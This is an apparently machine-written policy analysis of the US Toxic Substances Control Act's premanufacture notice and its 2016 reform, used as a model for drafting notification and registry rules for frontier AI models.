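# The Toxic Substances Control Act's premanufacture notice as a model for AI pre-deployment rules

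## How the 1976 notice worked and who had to prove what

The *Toxic Substances Control Act* (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976, is the main US law on industrial chemicals. It lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control a chemical at any stage from manufacture to disposal. A firm must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it first makes or imports a new chemical. EPA has run this system since 1979, so it provides one of the longer records available to anyone drafting a rule that would require AI developers to notify a government before releasing a model.

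Congress passed TSCA to fill gaps in earlier laws, which either dealt with pollution at the end of a chemical's life or restricted particular uses, such as pesticides (Yen and Bowers, 2021, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). Markell, in *An Overview of TSCA, its History and Key Underlying Assumptions*, traces the legislation to a 1971 report by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, which argued for broader regulation. TSCA excludes pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics, tobacco, nuclear material and firearms, but covers most other chemicals in commerce. EPA may restrict a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk". Congress never defined that phrase, and until a 2016 reform, deciding whether a risk was unreasonable included weighing the costs of the restriction.

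### From the laboratory to the Inventory

A firm with a new product first checked the TSCA Inventory, EPA's list of chemicals in US commerce. Chemicals on the list counted as existing and needed no premanufacture notice, while any others counted as new. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, reports that about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when reviews began. All of them were exempt from the notice as existing chemicals.

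The Act also allowed exemptions from the notice. Firms could make small quantities solely for research without one, provided they warned their researchers of any health risk they had reason to suspect. For test marketing, a firm could apply for an exemption, and EPA had 45 days to answer. Congress also let EPA exempt whole classes of chemicals by rule. *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* (1983), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists the classes EPA had in mind by the early 1980s: chemicals made in volumes below 10,000 kilograms a year, polymers, and chemicals used up at the site where they are made. Firms came to use the low-volume exemption often. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* list 13,267 low-volume applications, compared with 40,151 premanufacture notices. Exemption applications of all kinds now make up more than half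 of the new-chemical submissions EPA receives.

A firm that qualified for no exemption filed its notice. Congress specified the contents:

- the chemical's name, identity and molecular structure
- its proposed uses, and how much the firm expected to make for each
- its byproducts
- how many workers would come into contact with it, and for how long
- how the firm or its customers would dispose of it
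- any test data on health or environmental effects in the firm's "possession or control"
- a description of any other such data that the firm knew of or could reasonably find

A firm had to submit the results of tests it had already done, but it did not have to do any new ones. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that EPA could not order tests merely because a chemical was new. The European Economic Community at the time required every firm to submit a set list of test results, and more as production grew.

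EPA then had 90 days to review the notice and could add up to 90 more for good cause. The firm could also ask EPA to suspend the review period while it gathered information. If EPA raised no obstacle by the end of the review, the firm could start production. It reported this in a second filing, the notice of commencement, and EPA added the chemical to the Inventory. The chemical then counted as an existing one, and in most cases any other firm could make it without a premanufacture notice.

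By either EPA's or GAO's count, a large share of the chemicals in premanufacture notices never went into production. EPA counted 14,206 notices of commencement by June 2016, roughly one for every three premanufacture notices. GAO had given a higher figure of about 20,000 chemicals added to the Inventory by 2005.

The notice's estimates of production volumes and uses did not bind the firm either. The firm could exceed them without filing again unless EPA had issued a significant new use rule, which requires a new notice before anyone puts the chemical to the uses EPA has named.

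### What happened if EPA did nothing

Under the 1976 text, the firm could go ahead by default if the review period ended without a decision from EPA. EPA did not have to find the chemical safe or, for an ordinary new chemical, explain why it had allowed it. Congress asked for a published statement of reasons only in special cases, such as significant new uses, and even then the firm could start production without one.

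Critics call this default a presumption of safety. That phrase does not come from the statute, which instead states a policy that developing data "should be the responsibility of those who manufacture" chemicals. Senator Pearson, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Senate in March 1976 that the country could no longer assume that "what we do not know about a chemical substance cannot hurt us", in a speech that Markell quotes. Yet when EPA held no evidence on a chemical, the default outcome was the same as if the agency had made that assumption.

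The burden of proof has two parts, the duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing if the evidence is insufficient. Before 2016, EPA carried nearly all of both for new chemicals. EPA acknowledges in *About Using Predictive Models and Tools To Assess Chemicals under TSCA* that the burden of demonstrating risk or exposure fell on the agency.

Congress required firms to argue for safety in two provisions of the same section, though not in the ordinary review. A firm that wanted a test-marketing exemption from that review had to show, to EPA's satisfaction, that its chemical would not present any unreasonable risk. EPA could also list suspect chemicals, and a firm notifying one of those had to send data that it believed showed the absence of such a risk. The list made little difference in the early years because EPA first had to write a rule for each entry. In 1983 the Office of Technology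 Assessment reported that no notice had yet arrived with test results that EPA had required.

### What EPA had to find to stop a chemical

EPA had two main powers over a new chemical. Under section 5(e) of the act, it could propose an order limiting or prohibiting production if it made two findings. The first was that the available information was insufficient for "a reasoned evaluation" of the chemical's effects. The second was either that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk or that firms would make it in substantial quantities, with substantial release or human exposure. Under section 5(f), if EPA had a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, it had to act before the review period ended.

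EPA had to issue any proposed order at least 45 days before the review period ended, so it had 45 days to reach its findings unless the review was extended. The firm then had 30 days to object. If it filed specific objections, the order did not take effect, and EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction unless the objections persuaded it that its findings were wrong. The court could bar production while it considered the case.

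Missing data gave EPA only half of what it had to find under section 5(e). EPA also needed a reason to think the chemical might do harm. Without toxicity tests, that reason was usually a resemblance to a chemical with known bad effects, or else a forecast of large production and exposure. EPA might have neither for a chemical with an unfamiliar structure and modest sales. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that toxicity data matter least for chemicals that closely resemble well-studied ones and are critical for unusual ones, so the lack of tests mattered most where EPA had the least other evidence.

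Section 5(f) was even harder to use. GAO found that EPA had restricted four new chemicals through immediately effective rules, all in 1984. The rules forbid adding nitrites and similar agents to metalworking fluids that contain those chemicals, because the combination forms a substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

### How much evidence firms sent

The Office of Technology Assessment checked whether 740 notices included each of 45 items of information. The sample was every notice EPA received in the first two years of the program, up to June 1981, plus those from June 1982. More than 90% gave the chemical's identity, expected volume, uses, worker exposure and disposal method. About half gave no toxicity information at all, and only 17% reported any test bearing on cancer, birth defects or mutations, the three effects Congress had singled out.

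Somewhat reassuringly, firms reported toxicity data more often for chemicals in consumer products than for other chemicals, and more often for non-polymers than for polymers, which tend to be less hazardous. Even so, about 30% of notices for non-polymer consumer chemicals made in large volumes included no toxicity data.

Later figures are lower. EPA estimated for GAO that most notices contained no test data and only about 15% contained health or safety data. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, similarly reports that 67% of notices had no test data, 85% had no health data, and more than 95% had no data on toxicity to wildlife and ecosystems. The Office of Technology Assessment counted even a single toxicity result, which may explain part of the difference. Firms may also have submitted less data over time.

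### Why firms did not test

*To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) shows that cost cannot fully explain the missing test data in premanufacture notices. Tests can take more than a year, and GAO put the price of some at hundreds of thousands of dollars. But by the mid-1970s chemical companies were already running the Ames test, a quick bacterial screen for mutations, on products in development. Observers in 1976 had expected many notices to include Ames results, but few did. In 1983 a witness from the Office of Technology Assessment told the Senate that such a test cost $1,000 to $2,000 and that he did not think cost was the reason it was missing.

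Creager's explanation is partly political. The first White House draft, in 1970, would have made firms show that a new chemical met EPA's test standards before they sold it. Commerce Department lawyers removed that requirement before the bill reached Congress. The Senate put it back, the House would not accept it, and the bill died in two successive Congresses. The version that passed was negotiated with the industry, whose representatives said afterwards that they had accepted notification in exchange for lighter reporting duties. When EPA proposed in 1979 to reject notices that lacked required information, a Dow Chemical executive testified that the industry wanted the idea "completely removed". Under the Reagan administration, EPA gave up trying to standardise the data.

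Firms also had an incentive not to test. They had to give EPA whatever data they held, and one positive Ames result might be enough for the agency to demand more expensive tests. A firm that ran no tests had no results to disclose. Creager contrasts this with drugs, where the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and tests for genetic damage are routine, and cites figures showing that 7% of marketed drugs test positive for mutagenicity, compared with 20% of commercial chemicals. The comparison is only suggestive, since drugs and commercial chemicals differ in more than their legal treatment. Creager also concedes that it is hard to tell whether firms never ran the missing tests or ran them and withheld the results.

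### Prediction in place of data

EPA filled the gap by predicting toxicity from chemical structure, a method called structure-activity relationships. Its scientists searched for the tested molecules most similar to the new one, a step called analogue analysis. They then inferred that the new molecule would behave in much the same way. EPA says it may need to predict more than 150 attributes of a single chemical.

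The accuracy of EPA's models was uneven. GAO describes a 1993 comparison with European test results in which EPA's predictions identified slowly degrading substances well, but readily degrading ones less well. In a 2001 industry study of polymers, the models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong about algae in roughly a quarter of cases. EPA officials told GAO that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory purposes. They defended the models by saying that they used them only for screening and made them cautious, so that they would flag safe chemicals more often than they missed harmful ones. About 20% of notices went on from this screening to a detailed review.

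A small study, *EPAs methodology to inform TSCA pre-manufacturing notification decision-making* (Borotkanics and Locke, 2017), examined the evidence behind the restrictions that followed. It looked at chemicals that EPA had allowed onto the market under a consent order, a binding agreement in which the firm accepts conditions. The public Inventory flagged 266 of these chemicals, but only 33, decided between 1999 and 2012, had supporting analyses available online. The two researchers read EPA's technical report on each of the 33 and recorded the evidence EPA had used.

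Seventeen of the 33 notices included test data. EPA based about two-thirds of its decisions on human health mainly on analogue analysis, and the other third mainly on the firms' own tests. Those tests often did not address EPA's main concerns. EPA worried most often about lung damage (18 chemicals), harm to development (17) and harm to reproduction (17), but the 142 test results included one study on the lungs, five on development and three on reproduction. Bacterial mutation screens and short-term toxicity tests on rats and rabbits were far more common.

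Borotkanics and Locke say the sample is too small to stand for the whole program. It also contains only chemicals that EPA chose to regulate, so it gives no information about the ones EPA let through. Still, about half of these regulated chemicals came with test data, compared with the 15% of notices in general that had health or safety data. This difference fits Creager's argument. Data may have attracted orders, as a wary firm would have feared, or firms may test their riskier chemicals more.

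### Orders, withdrawals and influence

EPA's reviews affected many more chemicals than the four restricted under section 5(f) in a quarter of a century. GAO found that reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11%. Firms withdrew more than 1,600 notices, and EPA issued orders on more than 1,200 chemicals and wrote significant new use rules for about 570. EPA's final totals, up to June 2016, are 2,082 notices withdrawn in the face of action, 1,729 consent orders and 1,557 new-use rules that followed a review without an order. Together, these equal about 13% of all notices.

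Most of this process was bargaining between EPA and the firm. A firm could block a proposed order by objecting, but it then faced a possible court case and a delayed launch, so signing was often the quicker way to market. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a chemical for commercial cleaning products. EPA accepted its use by professional cleaners but worried about consumers. The firm accepted an order requiring more toxicity data before any new use and agreed not to contest it in court. In return, it could begin production for the commercial market.

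Withdrawals are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. EPA officials told GAO that firms often dropped a chemical when EPA asked for tests and the chemical's market was uncertain. This presumably kept out some harmful chemicals, along with some harmless ones whose sales would never have paid for the tests. The withdrawals are therefore good evidence that EPA had influence, but not that it used that influence on the right chemicals.

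In favor of leaving tests to the firm, the Office of Technology Assessment argued that skipping a test on a harmless chemical saves money for the firm and for society. EPA also told the office that firms usually supplied extra information when the agency telephoned to ask for it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The most important figure is the share of harmful chemicals that review missed, and none of these counts measures it. A hypothetical example shows what that share depends on.

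Suppose EPA receives 1,000 notices, 50 of them for harmful chemicals, and 15% of notices include health data, a rate that is the same for harmful and harmless chemicals. EPA catches 80% of the harmful chemicals with data and 30% of those without. On average, 7.5 harmful chemicals have data, and EPA catches 6 of them. The other 42.5 have none, and EPA catches about 13. In total, EPA catches about 19 harmful chemicals and lets about 31 through.

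Now suppose every notice must carry data, and that review wrongly flags 5% of the 950 safe chemicals.

| | 15% of notices carry data | Every notice carries data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chemicals caught | about 19 | 40 |
| Harmful chemicals passed | about 31 | 10 |
| Safe chemicals held up | left out of the example | about 48 |
| Additional chemicals to test | none | 850 |

The testing rule catches 21 more harmful chemicals, but it requires 850 more rounds of testing and raises 48 false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair to testing, because EPA's cautious models would also hold up some safe chemicals. Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on the price of a test. In 1971 an industry witness told the Senate that animal tests could cost $200,000 for one product, according to Creager. At that price, the extra testing would cost $170 million, or about $8 million for each additional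 harmful chemical caught. At $2,000 per test, the price of a bacterial screen, it would cost about $80,000 for each one, but a bacterial screen can't be expected to catch 80% of harms ranging from lung damage to birth defects.

The answer depends even more on the assumption that prediction from structure catches 30% of harmful chemicals. If it caught 60%, EPA would catch about 32 of the 50 without new testing, and test data on every chemical would add only eight or nine. Without an overall validation of its models, EPA could not say whether 30% or 60% was closer to the true rate.

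## Chemicals already on the market and the 2016 reform

Congress grandfathered the roughly 62,000 chemicals on the first TSCA Inventory, exempting them from the review required of new chemicals because they were already on the market. As GAO pointed out, the 1976 act allowed EPA to review the risks of these chemicals but did not require it to. A firm could therefore keep selling an existing chemical indefinitely without EPA ever reviewing it.

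According to GAO figures summarized by Bergeson & Campbell (2005), a law firm that specializes in chemical regulation, EPA had by 2005 reviewed only about 2% of the chemicals on the original Inventory, or roughly 1,200. EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 and restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Based on the restrictions that Yen and Bowers list, the five were polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), chlorofluorocarbons in aerosols, dioxin-contaminated waste, hexavalent chromium in some cooling towers, and asbestos. GAO gave the same count in 2009. Many of the other chemicals may well be harmless, but EPA had little data to judge by.

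### The circular testing rule

EPA could make firms test an existing chemical, but it had to write a regulation each time. It first had to find that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or had large production and exposure. The last two alternatives were the same as for an order on a new chemical.

Before EPA could order toxicity tests on a chemical, it needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, which usually comes from toxicity tests. EPA could also justify testing by showing large production and wide exposure, which it could establish without knowing anything about toxicity. But it still had to gather those figures itself and write a rule that would hold up in court. GAO blamed the small number of tests on this "costly and time-consuming burden", which fell on EPA rather than the companies.

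### The asbestos case

Restricting an existing chemical was harder than testing it. EPA had to show an unreasonable risk and control it "using the least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection. It also had to support the rule with "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than courts apply to most federal regulations.

In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA issued a rule that would have phased out most uses of asbestos, which causes lung cancer. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the rule.

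The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected to how EPA had chosen its remedy. EPA had mainly compared a ban with no further regulation. The court said it should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and moved to a harsher one only after showing that the milder one was inadequate. The court also found that EPA had given too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, including the possibility that brakes without asbestos would cause more road deaths. Finally, the court read "unreasonable" as requiring EPA to weigh costs. For one group of products, EPA's own figures put the cost at $200–300 million to save about seven lives over thirteen years, or $30–40 million per life.

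The bans that survived covered certain paper products and any new use of asbestos. Most asbestos products still being sold stayed on the market, but firms could not introduce new ones. GAO noted that the European Union and a number of other countries have largely banned asbestos.

The court sent the rule back to EPA, which could have tried again with a fuller comparison of options but did not return to a general asbestos ban for three decades. According to GAO, the legal threshold discouraged the agency from using its powers at all. That seems plausible, because ten years of work on one of the best-studied carcinogens had not been enough, and EPA had little reason to expect success with a chemical it knew less about.

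### How old chemicals gain an advantage

Suppose a factory uses an old degreasing solvent and a chemical company invents a safer one. The new solvent needs a notice and a review, and EPA may allow it on the market only under an order that requires ventilation, gloves or more tests. The old solvent needs no notice, and EPA probably lacks the evidence to restrict it, so the factory may keep using it even though it is more dangerous.

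This handicap was modest when most new chemicals cleared review in 90 days without new tests, but it grows as reviews get longer. In GAO's *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed*, manufacturers said that delays had hurt their customer relations and kept them out of markets. GAO warned that this could favor existing chemicals over "potentially safer new chemicals". It presented this as a possibility, not a measured effect, and new chemicals are not necessarily safer.

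A 2024 case shows how a long history on the market can protect a firm. Inhance Technologies treats plastic containers with fluorine, which creates PFAS, the persistent compounds often called "forever chemicals". EPA classed the process as a significant new use, found an unreasonable risk and ordered the company to stop. But Inhance had been operating since 1983, and the Fifth Circuit held that EPA could not call a forty-year-old process new. It threw out the orders, according to Fox Rothschild's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s Orders Regulating PFAS Under Significant New Use Rule* (2024). EPA could still use its powers over existing chemicals, but those are slower.

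### What Congress changed in 2016

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which President Obama signed on June 22, 2016, rewrote the rules for both new and existing chemicals. The main change for new chemicals was that EPA must now make an affirmative determination, a written finding on the risk of each chemical. The next step depends on that finding.

| EPA's finding | What follows |
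|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | EPA must ban or limit it |
| The information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation | EPA must issue an order that bans or limits it |
| Without sufficient information, the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | EPA must issue an order that bans or limits it |
| Firms will make it in substantial quantities, with substantial release or exposure | EPA must issue an order that bans or limits it |
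| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The firm may start production |

Missing data alone is now enough for EPA to issue an order. The order can allow production, but only with limits that protect against unreasonable risk.

Congress also reversed the default outcome. Before 2016, a firm could start production if EPA had not acted by the end of the 90-day review period. Now the firm must wait until EPA has made its finding and taken any action the finding requires, so a late review can delay the launch. When EPA is late, it must refund the firm's fee and still finish the review.

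In 2016 Congress let EPA require tests by order instead of by regulation. EPA also no longer has to find a possible risk before demanding tests it needs to review a notice or evaluate an existing chemical. According to EPA's *Table of Milestones under the Amended Toxic Substances Control Act*, the agency ordered tests on nine existing chemicals in January 2021. In June 2022 it issued the first order under its PFAS testing strategy, for a compound used in firefighting foam.

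Congress barred EPA from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. EPA must still consider the economic consequences when it chooses how to restrict an existing chemical, but it no longer has to prove that it has picked the least burdensome option. It must still support its restrictions with substantial evidence.

The 2016 reform also set a schedule for evaluating existing chemicals. EPA had to begin with ten, and to have at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation by the end of 2019. Each time it finishes one of these evaluations, it must pick another chemical to evaluate. An evaluation may take up to three years, with a possible six-month extension. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule to remove that risk.

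Congress let EPA charge chemical companies higher fees, which are meant to cover about a quarter of the program's costs.

After the 2016 reform, a premanufacture notice still does not have to include new test data, and EPA may still rely on predictions from chemical structure to find that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. Congress also told EPA to reduce animal testing, which gives the agency another reason to try prediction first. The reform changed the burden of proof so that the firm, rather than EPA, loses if evidence is lacking, but the firm has to produce evidence only when EPA asks for it.

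### Late reviews

GAO found in 2023 that EPA had met the 90-day limit for reviewing new chemicals less than 10% of the time. In May 2025 EPA reported a backlog of more than 500 new chemicals and a larger backlog of pesticide reviews, and announced that it would assign over 130 more specialists to work on both.

Staffing is part of the explanation. Congress gave EPA more findings to write and more existing chemicals to evaluate, and both jobs required many of the same scientists. GAO warned that without better workforce planning, EPA would keep struggling to hire and retain the people it needed to meet its deadlines. Manufacturing Dive reported that EPA asked for $131.9 million and about 452 full-time staff to run TSCA in fiscal year 2025. Michal Freedhoff, who then headed EPA's chemicals office, said that even "robust strategic plans" would be useless without the resources to carry them out.

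Money may not be the whole problem. EPA's inspector general reported in 2023 that the agency lacked the resources to ensure that reviews worked as intended, but also found inconsistencies in the reviews. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) concluded that EPA had no systematic process for managing and assessing the program's performance. Without one, it is hard to know how much more staff would speed up reviews.

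Reviews of existing chemicals have run late too. EPA finished its first ten evaluations in January 2021. It chose the next 20 chemicals in December 2019 but did not publish a draft evaluation of any of them until December 2023, about six months after the final evaluations were due. Restricting a chemical after its evaluation takes longer still. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists three of the first ten chemicals as still needing final rules from EPA in mid-2026.

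Even if EPA kept to its schedule of 20 chemicals every three and a half years, it would need more than 10,000 years to evaluate the 62,000 on the original Inventory. The real task is much smaller, because many of those chemicals are no longer made or are obvious low priorities. Still, most existing chemicals will stay on the market without a full evaluation for the foreseeable future.

### Changes of policy between administrations

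EPA's reading of the 2016 act has shifted between administrations. Under the first Trump administration, it evaluated each use of an existing chemical separately, so one chemical could pass for some uses and fail for others. In June 2021, under President Biden, EPA announced that it would revise its first ten evaluations, and it completed the revisions in January 2023. It began issuing a single finding for the "whole chemical" and stopped assuming that workers always wear protective equipment.

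By April 2026, EPA under the second Trump administration was finalizing a rule that would abandon the whole-chemical approach and let the agency leave some uses and exposures out of an evaluation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026).

New-chemical reviews changed as well. EPA had sometimes cleared a chemical for the uses named in its notice and relied on a significant new use rule to cover any others. In March 2021 it said that this practice and its assumptions about workers' exposure needed to follow the law more closely. In June 2023 it added a framework under which it promised to evaluate any new PFAS extensively before the chemical entered commerce. A firm's chances of clearance therefore depend partly on who holds office when its notice arrives, even though the statute has not changed since 2016.

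### "May present" and "not likely to present"

Chemical companies complain most about delay. According to Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process* (2023), the American Chemistry Council, their main trade association, argues that EPA's missed deadlines stifle innovation and put the US industry at a disadvantage. Manufacturers also told GAO that EPA's requirements were unclear, though they praised some parts of the program.

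A less obvious dispute is over the wording of the findings. Suppose EPA thinks a poorly studied chemical has a one-in-ten chance of presenting an unreasonable risk. In ordinary English, that chemical "may present" such a risk and is also "not likely" to present one. Yet EPA issues an order if it makes the first finding and lets the firm proceed freely if it makes the second.

Industry worries that EPA fills gaps in the data with worst cases and then treats a remote possibility as grounds for restriction. Trade groups made a similar argument about an existing chemical when they challenged EPA's 2024 asbestos rule, saying the agency had used "worst-case assumptions and not actual conditions of use". They dropped that point in May 2026, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Industry Petitioners’ Notice of Withdrawal of Issue* (2026).

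The statute supports EPA's caution when data are missing, because it calls for an order whenever information is insufficient, however unlikely the harm. Industry has a stronger case when EPA has adequate data and its remaining concern depends on an unlikely use or on workers not using safety equipment.

Environmental groups think EPA approves too many chemicals on too little evidence. On August 14, 2026, Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, announced that the Sierra Club and CHIPS Communities United were suing EPA over its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors. The suit is in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) quotes Earthjustice as saying that EPA found potential for "cancer, neurological harm, and even sudden death" and admitted that it lacked the information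 to calculate the risks.

EPA's consent orders let the companies begin production but require them to stop at set time limits unless they or an industry consortium submit certain test results. This gives EPA evidence that the notice did not contain and lets chipmakers have the chemicals in the meantime. But an order must protect against unreasonable risk from the first day. If EPA cannot calculate the risk, it is hard to see how it can be confident that its interim limits are strict enough.

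### The 2026 decisions on existing chemicals

On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit decided *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, a challenge to EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent that can kill people who breathe too much of it. The rule banned 40 of 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). It capped workers' average exposure over eight hours at 2 parts per million, compared with 25 under the existing federal workplace limit.

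The court threw out the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk on which it was based. It held that EPA had to judge each use separately and could not base the restrictions on one finding for the whole chemical. It also found no substantial evidence for EPA's assumption that workers go without protective equipment. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson 2026) concludes that EPA will need a strong record for its TSCA decisions and cannot dismiss evidence in that record without a robust justification.

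The same court that decided the asbestos case again found EPA's evidence too weak for broad bans, even though Congress had since removed the "least burdensome" test and the weighing of costs from the risk finding. The comparison has limits, because EPA did not fully defend the solvent rule. In May 2025 it told the court that it was reconsidering two of its legal positions and would not argue for them, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

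EPA may still be able to restrict most uses of the solvent. According to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026), the agency's original 2020 evaluation assessed each use separately and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53. But EPA will have to build a new record, and until it issues another rule, the 2024 bans and exposure limits do not apply.

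Judges have also faulted EPA for restricting too little. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back a rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving out exposure through waste disposal, wastewater and sewage sludge. The rule stayed in force because the parties had asked the court not to cancel it, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*. EPA now needs substantial evidence for leaving uses unrestricted as well as for restricting them.

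EPA proposed in 2022 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported, and issued its final rule in March 2024, 33 years after *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. The industry's challenge to the rule brought asbestos back before the Fifth Circuit, which had not ruled by the middle of 2026.

### Congress and the fees

EPA's authority to charge TSCA fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026, which gave Congress an occasion to reconsider the act. Early that year, House and Senate committees held hearings on draft bills to renew the fees and amend TSCA. The Senate hearing focused on new-chemical review. Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached. A stopgap spending law signed on September 2 extended the fee authority until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

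Democrats then won both chambers in November. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees, because they raise revenue, but would probably not change the rest of the act. In early December 2026, the fee authority was due to expire in less than a week.

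## Notice and registration rules for frontier AI, step by step

Laws in the European Union and California now require AI developers to report on their frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. A New York law will do the same from January 2027. All three are mainly notification rules, meaning the developer must inform a regulator or the public but doesn't need permission to release the model. Anyone drafting such a rule faces the choices Congress faced when it wrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976.

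In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose something close to a premanufacture notice. Each national government would keep a database of frontier models, and developers would have to register a model there before offering it to the public. The registry would set no safety standards and grant no licenses. They argue that licensing works in mature industries that understand how to reduce their risks, but that safety tests for AI were still too immature to enforce with confidence. They wanted governments first to learn which models exist and who is responsible for them, and to train staff who could judge developers' answers.

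They compare their registry with those for drugs, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Their chemical example is REACH, the EU's chemicals law, so the comparisons with TSCA below are not theirs. They also insist the registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, although the later uses they list for it include licensing, mandatory off-switches and restricted access to the most powerful models.

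### What counts as new

A chemical firm could search the TSCA Inventory to find out whether its product was new, because a chemical has a definite identity. But an AI developer can retrain a model, fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) or give it more computing power, and nobody has settled when the result becomes a different model. McKernon and colleagues point out that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and that by 2024 the name could cover at least fifty.

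Most rules first identify models by the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including how they protected the models and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York use the 10²⁶ figure in their laws. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk."

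McKernon and colleagues would register a model that passed any one of these thresholds:

- 10²⁶ training operations
- 10¹⁴ tokens (fragments of text or other data) of training data
- 10¹² parameters active while the model runs
- 10²³ training operations, for models that specialize in, or make it easier to cause harm in, areas such as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication

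They chose numbers that left out every model deployed before January 2024 but would cover the next generation. They would have preferred to test directly for dangerous capabilities, but thought the tests were not good enough yet. They also expected to revise the numbers continually, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computation.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford critique by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, argues that registration criteria may not track risk. It cites a drug-discovery model that ran on its makers' own server and, in less than six hours, generated 40,000 molecules that met a toxicity threshold by its own scoring, including the nerve agent VX. Such a model would fall far below 10²⁶ operations and probably below 10²³. Guha and colleagues also doubted that chatbots gave a would-be bioterrorist much more than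 libraries do. That doubt concerned the models of 2023 and may not hold for today's, but the point about small specialized models doesn't depend on it.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets its threshold by capability instead of computation. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". The test catches models with dangerous cyber abilities however little computation went into them, but not models that are dangerous in other ways. Because the test is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas a chemical firm could search the Inventory.

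Drafters who put a number in a statute must also decide who can change it. Senator Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only Congress could approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would leave the thresholds to regulators. The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also a House bill, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, a limit also noted in *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. If algorithms keep improving, this limit is backwards, because models below the threshold will become more dangerous and Commerce will need another act of Congress to regulate them.

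### New versions of old models

McKernon and colleagues propose handling updates by letting a developer register a family of models. The developer files full details only for the family's most capable member on each measure, such as size or computation. A later version needs a full new filing if it exceeds the family's previous best by 20%, or if it comes out more than a set time after the first registration, which they suggest should be two or three years. For any other version, the developer reports only the name. They borrowed the idea from drug registration, where one entry can cover several strengths of the same medicine.

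The 20% rule has a loophole if "previous best" includes versions that the developer registered by name only. If a company releases four successive versions, each using 19% more computation than the one before, the fourth uses about twice as much as the original (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0), yet none of the four needs a full filing. Measuring the increase from the last version that had a full filing would close the loophole.

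Developers would also have an incentive to put every model into one family. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues propose holding every model in a family to the requirements for its most capable member.

The FRONTIER bill would require a new report for any "substantial modification". It defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or adding a feature, if the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. Under TSCA, a change of use triggers a notice only after EPA writes a significant new use rule. The bill would put the duty on developers from the start, though they would decide whether a change was substantial, under criteria that Commerce would write.

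The bill also counts fine-tuning and other later training toward the 10²⁶ total. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it is therefore covered. The wording is less clear about a small company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model. Read literally, it might make that company a frontier developer too.

### Registering companies instead of models

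A drafter can avoid some of these problems by regulating the company. The FRONTIER bill would create a public registry of "large frontier developers", those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Each would have to file its name, addresses, owners and contact people, renew the filing every year and pay a fee. The filing would contain no information about the developer's models.

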